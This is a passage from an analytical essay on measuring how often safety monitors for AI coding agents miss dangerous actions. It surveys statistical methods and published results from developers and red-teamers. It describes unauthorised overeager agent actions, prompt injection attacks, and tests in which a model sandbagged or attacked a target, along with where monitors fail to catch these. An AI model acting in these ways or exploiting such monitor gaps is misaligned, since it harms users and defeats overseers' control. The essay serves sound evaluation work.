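| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3,470 | 1 in 51,900 |

The method gives a better result with tests than without them. Even an expert who gives the claim only a 50% chance gets a worst-case failure rate within a factor of two of the one claimed. But no number of tests can bring the result below 1 in 100,000, because the pessimistic prior gives no probability to lower failure rates. Bishop and colleagues show that an expert can get below this floor by giving some probability to the software having no faults at all, though that is hard to believe of a language model.

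The table also shows how much of the answer comes from the expert. On their own, 1,000 failure-free tests give an upper confidence bound of 1 in 334. With the 99% prior, they give a worst-case chance of 1 in 73,000. The two figures measure different things, since the second is an average over the expert's beliefs and not a bound. But 1,000 tests cannot distinguish a miss rate of 1 in 73,000 from one of 1 in 7,300.

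Suppose an expert starts out 99% confident that the monitor's miss rate is at most 1 in 100,000. No number of passed tests raises the expert's worst-case confidence in that bound, because the remaining 1% of their belief may be on rates just above it, which tests can't distinguish from the bound itself. Passed tests do raise worst-case confidence in a weaker bound. After the monitor passes 30,000 tests, worst-case confidence that its miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 is 99.93% for this expert, and 93.7% for one who started out 50% confident in the 1 in 100,000 bound.

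Vaguer prior beliefs also increase the number of tests needed. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) considered the claim that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands without failure. With a fully specified flat prior, supporting this claim takes 4,602 failure-free tests. When they kept only what the flat prior implies about two failure rates, 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and assumed the worst about the rest of the prior, the requirement rose to 46,861 tests.

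### What one miss does

Suppose the monitor misses one of the 30,000 test demands. The expert's "at most 1 in 100,000" includes zero, so a pessimist may put the whole 99% on a monitor that never misses. The miss rules out that monitor, so all the belief moves to the 1% left for failure rates above 1 in 100,000, and the worst-case chance of missing the next demand rises to nearly 100%. Salako and Muhammad defend this strange-looking result on the grounds that the expert's statement was compatible with such a prior. The expert can avoid it by saying more, including that the software is very good but not perfect.

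If the expert also says that the miss rate is certainly no lower than 1 in a million, the worst-case chance of missing the next demand after the same miss falls from near certainty to about 1 in 93,500. This result is worrying for the opposite reason, because a claim that hardly anyone would dispute has made the answer too reassuring. Under the classical formula, a monitor with one miss in 30,000 demands has not shown a miss rate of even 1 in 10,000, yet this expert can still put its chance of missing the next demand more than nine times lower than that.

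A monitor that can make two kinds of error has a similar problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a self-driving car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned movement or intervenes. In the paper's example, an assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor's total error rate is extremely low, and certain that it isn't zero. A single false alarm can still permanently reduce worst-case confidence to zero, because the prior allows for a good monitor whose only errors are misses. To avoid this, the assessor must justify a minimum rate for each kind of error separately.

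### Where could 99% come from?

For conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini considered evidence from design, proof and the record of the development process. Designers can keep a program simple and change a trusted design only in small steps. Mathematicians can prove that a program meets its specification, although the specification may not describe the world correctly. In the 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false, and that there was little hard evidence of how well recommended practices worked.

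The argument from process can be quantified. If a development method has produced n successful products in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 99% therefore takes 98 successes in a row. A success here would be a monitor known to miss fewer than 1 in 100,000 dangerous actions. Showing that for one monitor in operation, at ten demands a day, would take 82 years without a miss. Testing would be quicker, but each of the 98 monitors would have to pass 299,572 tests without a miss, and a developer able to do that could run the same test on the new monitor instead of relying on the track record.

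Each of these kinds of evidence is weaker for a neural monitor. An inspector cannot read its design, and there is no specification to prove it against. Replacing the underlying language model is not a small change to a trusted design, even if the monitor's instructions stay the same. The Sizewell B assessors could examine the source code and still did not accept a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. An expert who claims 99% confidence that a neural monitor's failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000 is claiming a probability ten times lower, with weaker evidence.

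Salako and Muhammad list several sources of evidence: independent test results, robustness analyses, the rigour of development and experience with comparable systems. They also recommend formal methods of questioning experts, which nuclear risk studies have used for decades. They don't expect these methods to produce one correct number, and they advise assessors to repeat the calculation with other defensible values. The assessor must also avoid counting evidence twice. If the expert's 99% came partly from watching the monitor pass 30,000 tests, the assessor can't use those tests again to raise it. Experience with comparable systems may lower confidence. If earlier monitors of the same type missed several dangerous actions in a hundred, an expert needs a specific reason to think the new one is a thousand times better.

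### Machine learning and the safety case

Researchers have applied these methods to neural networks since at least 2020, when Zhao, Banks and colleagues, in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, combined partial prior knowledge from development with operating data to make worst-case predictions. For language models, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, replace the single prior with a range of plausible ones and report the resulting range of answers, weighting each kind of task by how often users bring it. This is more honest than defending a single prior. Their model assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, and they say it does not fit agents, whose later steps depend on earlier ones. It fits a monitor that judges each command without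 memory better than it fits the agent being monitored, but similar test cases are still a problem because their results may be correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when an assessor allows for dependence between tests and has only weak prior evidence, a growing run of successes can eventually reduce worst-case confidence.

A safety case uses judgement more broadly. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in a fragment of an argument that an AI system could not help people carry out cyberattacks. They found that 95% confidence in the whole fragment required 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. By the same arithmetic, 99% would require about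 99.86% in each. Both figures assume that the parts are independent and must all hold. Several different arguments for the same claim might together give more confidence.

Barrett and colleagues still recommend estimating confidence part by part, because it makes developers look for doubts and shows which ones matter most to the conclusion. They also tried using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce but does not make them correct, and language models judging a monitor built on a similar model may share its blind spots.

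In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) defend safety cases but criticise most of those proposed for advanced AI for concentrating on testing the finished system. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash. Design decisions also provide some evidence about monitors. For example, Anthropic chose to hide the agent's explanations from its classifier. This is a good reason to trust the monitor more than one without this protection, but nobody has a way to convert it into a probability that the miss rate is below 1 in 100,000.

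*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that testing alone is not enough when people need very high confidence in a system, and that engineers must thoroughly understand how its critical parts work inside. Engineers do not understand neural monitors that well today. One response is to keep neural networks out of the part that guards against failure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls this a reasonable design choice, because the guard needs more assurance than the component it watches. A fixed rule that blocks a particular deletion command fits this design, since an engineer can read it and work out what it will do. But developers turned to language models as monitors because they cannot write fixed rules for every way an agent might do harm.

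## Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

Showing a miss rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 failure-free tests because each test gives only a yes or no, and most tests use demands the monitor was unlikely to miss. People who work on physical simulations, finance and manufacturing often need to estimate probabilities this small, and have methods that concentrate the effort where failures are likely. Since 2024, researchers have adapted several of these methods to language models. The methods can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but most produce an estimate rather than an upper confidence bound.

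### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws hard cases more often than they occur in real use and then corrects for having done so. The tester needs to know p(x), the probability of each demand x in real use, and chooses a second distribution q(x), the proposal, which favours demands the monitor may miss. The tester then draws N demands from q, runs the monitor on each, and gives every miss a weight of p(x)/q(x). The estimated miss rate is

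(1/N) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × missᵢ

where missᵢ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as q can produce every demand that the monitor might miss.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions is of a hard kind, and the monitor misses 1% of those and catches everything else. Its true miss rate is then 1 in 100,000. A tester runs the monitor on 10,000 dangerous actions, half of them of the hard kind, and sees about 50 misses. Each miss has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated miss rate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, which is 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million tests to produce 50 misses.

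The estimate is accurate only if the weights are. If the hard kind actually makes up 1 in 500 dangerous actions, the true miss rate is twice the estimate. A kind of failure that nobody expected can cause a larger error. Suppose another 1 in 10,000 dangerous actions is of a kind the tester doesn't know about, and the monitor misses all of them. The true miss rate is now 11 in 100,000. The method is still right on average, but there is a 61% chance that none of these actions appears among the 5,000 tests outside the hard kind. The tester then still reports about 1 in 100,000, which is eleven times too low. If one of them does appear, it has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to 21 in 100,000.

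Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the weights in a sample can look stable even when an important kind of failure is missing, because the proposal distribution rarely draws the cases with the largest weights. No check on the observed weights can rule out a missing kind of failure.

Wu and Hilton (2024) did early work on language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They took three very small models and picked outputs with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method then had 65,536 runs to estimate the same probabilities. Importance sampling did best, ahead of methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations, but it sometimes found no input that produced the target output and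 returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton dealt with the zeros by using the true probabilities to fit an adjustment to each method's results. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice.

Wu and Hilton could calculate p(x) exactly because they built their inputs from independently drawn tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody has a formula that gives p(x) for the dangerous actions of real agents. A tester could have a language model write the test actions and calculate p(x) from its output probabilities, but the resulting miss rate would apply to that model's actions, which may differ from those in real use.

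More recent work mostly holds the input fixed and estimates how often the random choices in a model's output lead to a bad result. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used deliberately unsafe versions of five models as proposals. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. Yang and colleagues trained the proposal to produce the rare event and tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion. In the family of events they could verify best, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for probabilities below 1 in 10 million, even counting the training. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of their two models, 95% of estimates for such events fell within a factor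 of about 16 of the truth on average. With an error that large, an estimate of 1 in 100,000 could mean a true probability anywhere from 1 in 6,300 to 1 in 1.6 million.

These methods would estimate a monitor's chance of missing one particular command, not its miss rate over all dangerous commands. The two can differ greatly. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful queries without trying to defeat any safeguard, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query to the model Phi-4, it rose from an estimated 5 in a trillion to 1 in 670.

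### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches a rare event in stages. Many monitors give each action a suspicion score and block it if the score is high enough. Let S measure how harmless a dangerous action looks to the monitor, so that a miss occurs when S reaches some level L_K. The tester sets easier levels L₁, L₂ and so on below it, and uses the identity

P(S ≥ L_K) = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ given S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ L_K given S ≥ L_K₋₁)

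The tester starts with, say, 1,000 demands and keeps those that reach the first level. The tester then copies these until there are 1,000 again, varies the copies at random and repeats the process at the next level. If a tenth of the 1,000 reach the next level each time, the estimate after five levels is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. This takes 5,000 scored demands, plus the work of producing the variations.

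The varied copies have to be as realistic as the original demands, because errors multiply across levels. If 10% of real demands would pass each level but only 7% of the varied copies do, the final estimate is six times too low.

Parulekar and Liu tried splitting on Wu and Hilton's test set, varying the model's internal activations instead of its text. This required fitting a statistical description of normal activations, and the estimate is unbiased only if that description is right. Their estimates centred closer to the truth than those of the best rival activation method but were more scattered, and they traced some severe underestimates to the fitted description. The rival method tended to overestimate the miss rate, which is the better error for a safety claim, and it scored better when underestimates were penalised heavily.

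*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works without the fitted description. The method pauses a model partway through its responses, sorts the unfinished texts into groups, and makes more copies in groups that few texts have reached. It then divides each group's probability among its copies. The model itself writes every continuation, so the estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups.

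The grouping still matters a lot in practice. One experiment estimated the probability of a toxic story, which was about 1 in 81,000, using 14,336 samples per run. With the best grouping, the method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone made it less than half as efficient. Random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs, even though it too is unbiased. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the probability being estimated.

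### Extrapolating from near misses

A failure-free test makes no use of how close the monitor came to missing something. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other extremes, can use that information. Under fairly weak conditions, the scores above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(S > u + y) = ζ × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here ζ is the share of scores above u, σ sets the scale, and ξ describes the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes ζe^(−y/σ). A positive ξ means a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means the scores have an upper limit. The tester fits σ and ξ to the scores above u, then uses the formula to calculate the probability of a score beyond the point where the monitor would miss.

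Suppose a monitor catches all 10,000 dangerous actions in a test. The 500 that looked most harmless lie above a threshold u, the fit gives a scale of 1 and a shape of 0, and a miss would require a score 8.5 above u. The estimated miss rate is 0.05 × e^(−8.5), or about 1 in 98,000. Keeping everything else the same and changing only the shape gives:

| Shape ξ | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|
| −0.09 | 1 in 195 million |
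| −0.05 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 0 | 1 in 98,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 0.09 | 1 in 11,000 |

All of these shapes are compatible with the data. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of scores above the threshold, which gives 0.045 for 500 scores. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 10,000 such scores, or 200,000 tests in total. The estimated failure rate would then still range from 1 in 51,000 to 1 in 222,000 within two standard errors, whereas 299,572 failure-free tests would support a rate below 1 in 100,000 without any assumption about the tail. Even the highest failure rate in the table is lower than the tests alone can support, since 10,000 tests without a miss show only that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300.

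Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows that the fitted shape can easily mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's input appeared to raise ξ for its toxicity scores by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The toxicity scores also could not exceed 1, and many were just below that limit. On this scale, the tails of four models' scores looked very heavy, with ξ around 0.9 to 1.2. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, and fitted only the top 1%, ξ was close to zero or slightly negative. A monitor that reports suspicion as a probability could cause the same problem.

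The best-known use of this approach for AI safety is by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They wanted to predict the worst result among tens of thousands of queries from a test of at most 1,000. For each query they measured the probability p that the model would give a particular harmful output, and converted it to a score ψ = −log(−log p). They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores,

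log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

and extended it to the score that 1 query in n should exceed, which is −(log n + b)/a. A straight line here amounts to assuming a shape of zero.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, forecasting the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Over all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% were. About a third of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. These are good results for such small samples, but a forecast that could be off by a factor of ten can't distinguish a monitor that misses 1 in 100,000 from one that misses 1 in 10,000. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, and they warn that people may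 adapt their queries to the model.

The method did worse on more natural data. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They divide the error into random noise, curvature in the tail, and the effect of rare kinds of input missing from the test set. The last is the most worrying for a monitor, because scores on familiar attacks may be no help in predicting the score on an unfamiliar one. They reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings by training the model until its worst cases followed the line. A developer could try this with a monitor, but the result would still depend on whether the training cases included the rare kinds of input.

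### Zero successes at prepared checkpoints

To test whether an agent could complete a long dangerous task, evaluators can divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one, and see whether it completes that part. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what evaluators can conclude if the agent fails every time. The same calculation would apply to a monitor if harm could occur only after the monitor missed several actions in a row, with each miss counting as a success for the agent.

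In their model, the agent must pass k milestones in order and has B attempts, each at a single milestone. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs k successes in a row, and such a run can end in only B − k + 1 places. Its chance of finishing is therefore at most

(B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

where pᵢ is its chance of passing milestone i. For one pass through four milestones the first factor is 1, so a chance of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to about 5.6% per milestone. Thirteen failures at each milestone, 52 in all, are enough to show this at 95% confidence, compared with 299,572 failures at the whole task.

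More attempts require more evidence, and how much more depends on what a failure costs the agent. Checkpoints, where the agent's progress is safe, divide the task into segments. When the risk is small and B is large, the number of failures needed is about

ln(1/α) × (Bᵃ/(a! × ε))^(1/K)

where ε is the acceptable chance that the agent finishes and α is again 0.05 for 95% confidence. The letter a stands for the number of segments the agent would rarely complete within its B attempts, and K for the number of milestones in them. With four milestones, 10,000 attempts and an ε of 1 in 100,000, the formula gives about 530 failures if each one sends the agent back to the start (a = 1) and about 240,000 if it keeps all its progress (a = 4).

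Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also reanalysed a published evaluation in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. These results imply, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 attempts if they erase none.

These bounds assume that the success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as those in real use, whatever has happened before. The paper calls this the transport assumption, and the audit does not test it. It could fail if a prepared state differs from one the agent reaches by itself, or if the agent learns from its failures. The model also assumes that the agent cannot bypass a milestone. The paper cites earlier findings that milestone tests can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

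The assumption also fails if the monitor's mistakes share a cause. If mistaking the first step of a task for harmless leads the monitor to misread the other steps, the chances for each step can't be multiplied together. If any kind of dependence between steps is possible, the 52 failures support a bound of only about 1 in 18, the same as 52 tests of the whole task.

### Bounds and estimates

A failure-free test gives a guaranteed bound if its demands are independent and come from the same mix as real use. The checkpoint calculation also gives one, but under the much stronger transport assumption. Tail extrapolation gives only an estimate, because data below the miss point cannot prove that the curve continues as assumed beyond it.

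Importance sampling can give a bound if the tester knows p and q exactly and includes enough ordinary demands to keep the weights from becoming very large. The ordinary demands then protect against unexpected kinds of failure. The example above had about 5,000 of them, which can rule out an unknown kind of dangerous action that the monitor always misses only if that kind makes up more than about 1 in 1,700 dangerous actions. Splitting has the same weakness. Its estimate can be unbiased, as it is in Liu and colleagues' method, and still be zero most of the time. When splitting relies on a fitted distribution, the estimate may also be biased.

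None of these experiments measured the miss rate of a monitor. The methods that search for failures would be most useful for showing that a monitor is not good enough. Suppose importance sampling finds 50 misses of a known kind and, with the correct weights, the estimate is that misses of this kind add 1 in 2,000 to the miss rate. The monitor's overall miss rate is then almost certainly above 1 in 10,000, because any kinds of failure the tester overlooked can only raise it.

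## What published tests of working monitors show

Developers test working monitors by showing them dangerous actions and counting how many they allow. Most published miss rates are between 4% and 17%. It takes little testing to show that rates this high exceed the target. A monitor that missed 1 in 10,000 dangerous actions would have a 99.5% chance of catching 52 in a row, so even one miss in 52 is good evidence that the true rate is higher.

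### Auto mode in March 2026

In March 2026 Anthropic published results for the full auto mode system, which then ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most informative test used 52 real *overeager* actions, which are dangerous steps an agent took to help the user but without the user's authorisation. Auto mode missed 17% of them, or 9 of the 52. If the cases are independent, the two-sided 95% interval for the miss rate is 8% to 30%. At those rates, the fleet with 3,650 dangerous actions a year would have between 300 and 1,100 harms a year, compared with fewer than one at the 1 in 10,000 target.

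The test set is small because each case required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice and label it. Either an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. If 1 action in 100,000 is dangerous, as in the example fleet, it takes about 5.2 million actions to produce 52 cases.

False alarms are much easier to measure than misses. Nearly all ordinary actions are harmless, so a tester can take any sample of traffic and look closely only at the few actions the monitor blocked. Anthropic ran auto mode on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about 40. The interval is 0.3% to 0.5%, and a larger sample would be quick to collect, since the example fleet produces 10,000 actions every 15 minutes. The same sample would be useless for measuring misses, because at the fleet's rate of danger there is only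 about a 10% chance that it contains even one dangerous action.

A false alarm rate of 0.4% would still give the fleet about 4,000 false alarms a day, alongside about 8 correct blocks. Users can tolerate this because, after a false alarm, the agent usually finds another way to do the job in one retry.

To get more test cases, Anthropic also generated 1,000 attempts to leak data. Auto mode missed 5.7% of these, with a confidence interval of 4.3% to 7.3%. This result is far more precise than the one for real overeager actions, but it applies only to generated leaks. The two intervals do not overlap, so the difference in miss rates is unlikely to be chance. A tester with only the synthetic set would have estimated a miss rate about a third of the one on the real cases.

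In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but mistakenly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The company tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. Because this weakness remained, more testing would have made the estimate more precise but would not have brought it down towards 1 in 10,000.

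### A harder test by outside researchers

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation, came a month later. The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine work on computer infrastructure. Each made the user's aim clear but left something else vague, such as which files or servers the agent should touch. Agents working on these requests produced 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each action with a reference answer.

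Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, because the fixed rules allowed the others without review. Among those 160, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The two miss rates together imply that about 36% of the dangerous actions never reached the classifier, so auto mode would have missed them even with a perfect classifier.

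Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict the 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests and real work contains a different mix. But the ambiguity they tested is close to the weakness the developer had found, which was judging what a user had agreed to. The false alarm rate on these requests was also about 80 times the rate on ordinary traffic, so the classifier had trouble telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones, rather than simply being too lenient.

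### Auto mode in August 2026

By August, Anthropic had changed the classifier, partly in response to tests by Apollo Research, a UK company that evaluates AI systems. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

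That total includes the attacks that Apollo had shared, so part of the improvement may come from fixing known cases. Apollo also kept a set of attacks that the developer never saw. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Suppose the set contained 1,000 attacks and the old version missed 120. The new version would catch about 60 of these and miss about 18 others, leaving about 78 misses. Almost a quarter of them would be new, a risk that Littlewood warned comes with any repair.

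Neither company has published the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the 7% miss rate. Seven misses in 100 attacks would give a 95% interval of 3% to 14%, and 70 in 1,000 would give 5.5% to 8.8%. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot to develop the method and gives no rates. Apollo expects to repeat such campaigns when developers release new versions of their monitors. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything its agents do unprompted, and cautions against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use.

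The largest published test compared auto mode with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did nothing, but the vendor recorded each tester's choice. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and missed 116.

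Auto mode missed 116 of 1,053 commands, or 11.0%, with an interval of 9.2% to 13.1% if all the commands are independent. That is doubtful, because Anthropic does not give the number of *different* commands. If the study used 100, each about ten times, and auto mode always made the same decision on the same command, the result would amount to about 11 misses in 100, with an interval of 6% to 19%. With only ten different commands and one miss, the interval would be 0.3% to 45%. The surrounding session also varied, so the repeats were not identical, and the correct interval is probably wider than 9.2% to 13.1% but narrower than in these extreme cases.

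The announcement also gives no false alarm rate for the August version, so the fall from 17% in March to 11% in August would be hard to interpret even if both tests had used the same kind of demand.

### No successes in 720 attempts

The same announcement contains a result that looks much closer to the target. The company Trajectory Labs tested *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file so that an agent reading it will work for the attacker. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Anthropic, which commissioned the test, reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode.

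If the 720 attempts were independent, the upper confidence bound on the success rate would be 0.42%, or 1 in 240. If the ten runs of each scenario always gave the same result, the test would amount to 72 attempts and the bound would be 4.1%, or 1 in 25. The true bound lies between the two.

A more serious problem is that the success rate measures the agent and the monitor together. An injection succeeds only if the agent follows the hidden instructions and the monitor then allows the harmful action. Trajectory Labs also ran the attacks with permission checks switched off, and on average only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models. If that average covers the same three models, with 720 attempts each, that is 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. So the agents resisted almost every attack without a monitor, and the monitor may have had only about two harmful actions to stop.

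Two catches in two demands give an upper bound of 78% on the miss rate. The test was also easy enough that a monitor that allows everything could pass it. With a success rate of 0.09%, such a monitor would have about an even chance of getting through 720 attempts without a success, and about a one in seven chance of doing so across all three models. If auto mode made no difference, both successes would fall in the unmonitored runs a quarter of the time.

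The result can't support a claim about the monitor, though users benefit from a resistant agent as much as from a good monitor. That protection could disappear with a less resistant agent. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who commented on the announcement the next day, accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result.

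The test was more demanding for OpenAI's Codex, whose reviewing agent is called Auto-review. With full access and no review, 19.03% of attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded (137 of 720). With Auto-review on, 5.83% succeeded (42 of 720), so about 31% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked still got through. The sandbox, which full access removes, may have stopped some of the others, so 31% is not quite the reviewer's own miss rate. Anthropic adds that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review, which might do better.

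### Figures from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's own tests of Auto-review gave better results. These tests report *recall*, the share of dangerous cases that a monitor catches, so the miss rate is 100% minus the recall. Trębacz and colleagues found these rates:

| Test of Auto-review | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Synthetic prompt injections, three kinds of attack | 99.3% | 0.7% |
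| Synthetic prompt injections, all kinds | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| Hard part of MonitoringBench, a benchmark for monitors | 96.1% | 3.9% |

They used synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The Claude Code test set had only 52 real cases for much the same reason. The 0.7% miss rate is the lowest in any of these published tests, but it excludes destructive deletions and data tampering. Including them makes the rate 14 times higher. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of the apparent misses are disputes about the labels.

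None of the safety results comes with a sample size, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a confidence interval. The smallest test that could give a recall of 99.3% has one miss in 134 cases, and the confidence interval for its miss rate would reach up to about 4%. The 96.1% on MonitoringBench is the share of sessions in which Auto-review would reject at least one action, even one unrelated to the attack. In the usability test, Auto-review refused 0.9% of requests that users had approved. If it refused harmless actions at that rate, independently, it would reject at least one in about 17% of sessions with 20 reviewed actions. Some of the sessions counted as catches could therefore be ones where it rejected only harmless actions.

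OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives much larger numbers for a different monitor, which reads an agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with its new model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulated environment. The monitor flagged 34 of them, or 0.063%, for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. This rate doesn't measure how often the monitor missed serious cases. If it had missed half of them, there would have been 68 serious cases and the published figure would still be 34.

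OpenAI also has a higher severity level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. In real traffic, every alert at this level has been a false alarm, so OpenAI has to invent such cases to test the monitor on them.

The recall figures the card does report vary enormously with the kind of misbehaviour. In one test, researchers told GPT-6 Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor with access to all its reasoning and actions caught every successful attack, though OpenAI notes that the actions were highly incriminating. In another, they told the model to do deliberately poor work. The first layer of the production monitor caught almost none of this on 400 exam questions and less than half on 50 programming tasks, even when nobody had told the model to hide what it was doing. Poor work involves no obviously dangerous command, so a monitor has much less to notice. A single miss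 rate for a monitor therefore averages over very different results.

Google has published less. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, write that Google DeepMind has analysed a million coding tasks and that it measures coverage, recall and response time for its monitoring of internal agents, but they give no values for these measures. They report that most of the events the monitor flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness, the same kind of behaviour as in the 52 real cases.

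The developers are cautious about what such figures mean. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure false negative rates on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and they do not expect systems of this type to do so in the future.

### How far the results are from the target

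For a rough sense of scale, the weakest safety integrity level for low demand mode, level 1, requires a miss rate below 10%.

| Test | Miss rate | 95% interval | Level | Multiple of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests | 81% | 74% to 87% | None | 8,100 |
| Auto mode, real overeager actions | 17% | 8% to 30% | None | 1,700 |
| Auto mode, commands shown to testers | 11% | 9% to 13% or wider | None | 1,100 |
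| Auto-review, synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | No counts | 1 | 970 |
| Auto mode, Apollo's attacks after changes | 7% | No counts | 1 | 700 |
| Auto mode, synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 4% to 7% | 1 | 570 |
| Auto-review, MonitoringBench sessions | 3.9% | No counts | 1 | 390 |
| Auto-review, three kinds of injection | 0.7% | No counts | 2 | 70 |

The levels are based only on the measured rates. For the real overeager actions and the testers' commands, the intervals extend below 10%, so the true rates could be just low enough for level 1. Even the lowest rate in the table is seven times the 1 in 1,000 that assessors accepted for the protection software at Sizewell B.

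Test sets may contain unusually hard cases, so the miss rate in real use could be far lower. But suppose auto mode misses 17% of actions like the 52 real ones and catches every other dangerous action. Its overall miss rate would be 1 in 10,000 or lower only if actions like those 52 made up at most 1 in 1,700 of all dangerous actions. The 52 came from ordinary work at the company that makes the monitor, and overeagerness is the kind of behaviour that developers report most often. Nobody has shown that real use includes enough easier cases to make such actions that rare a share.

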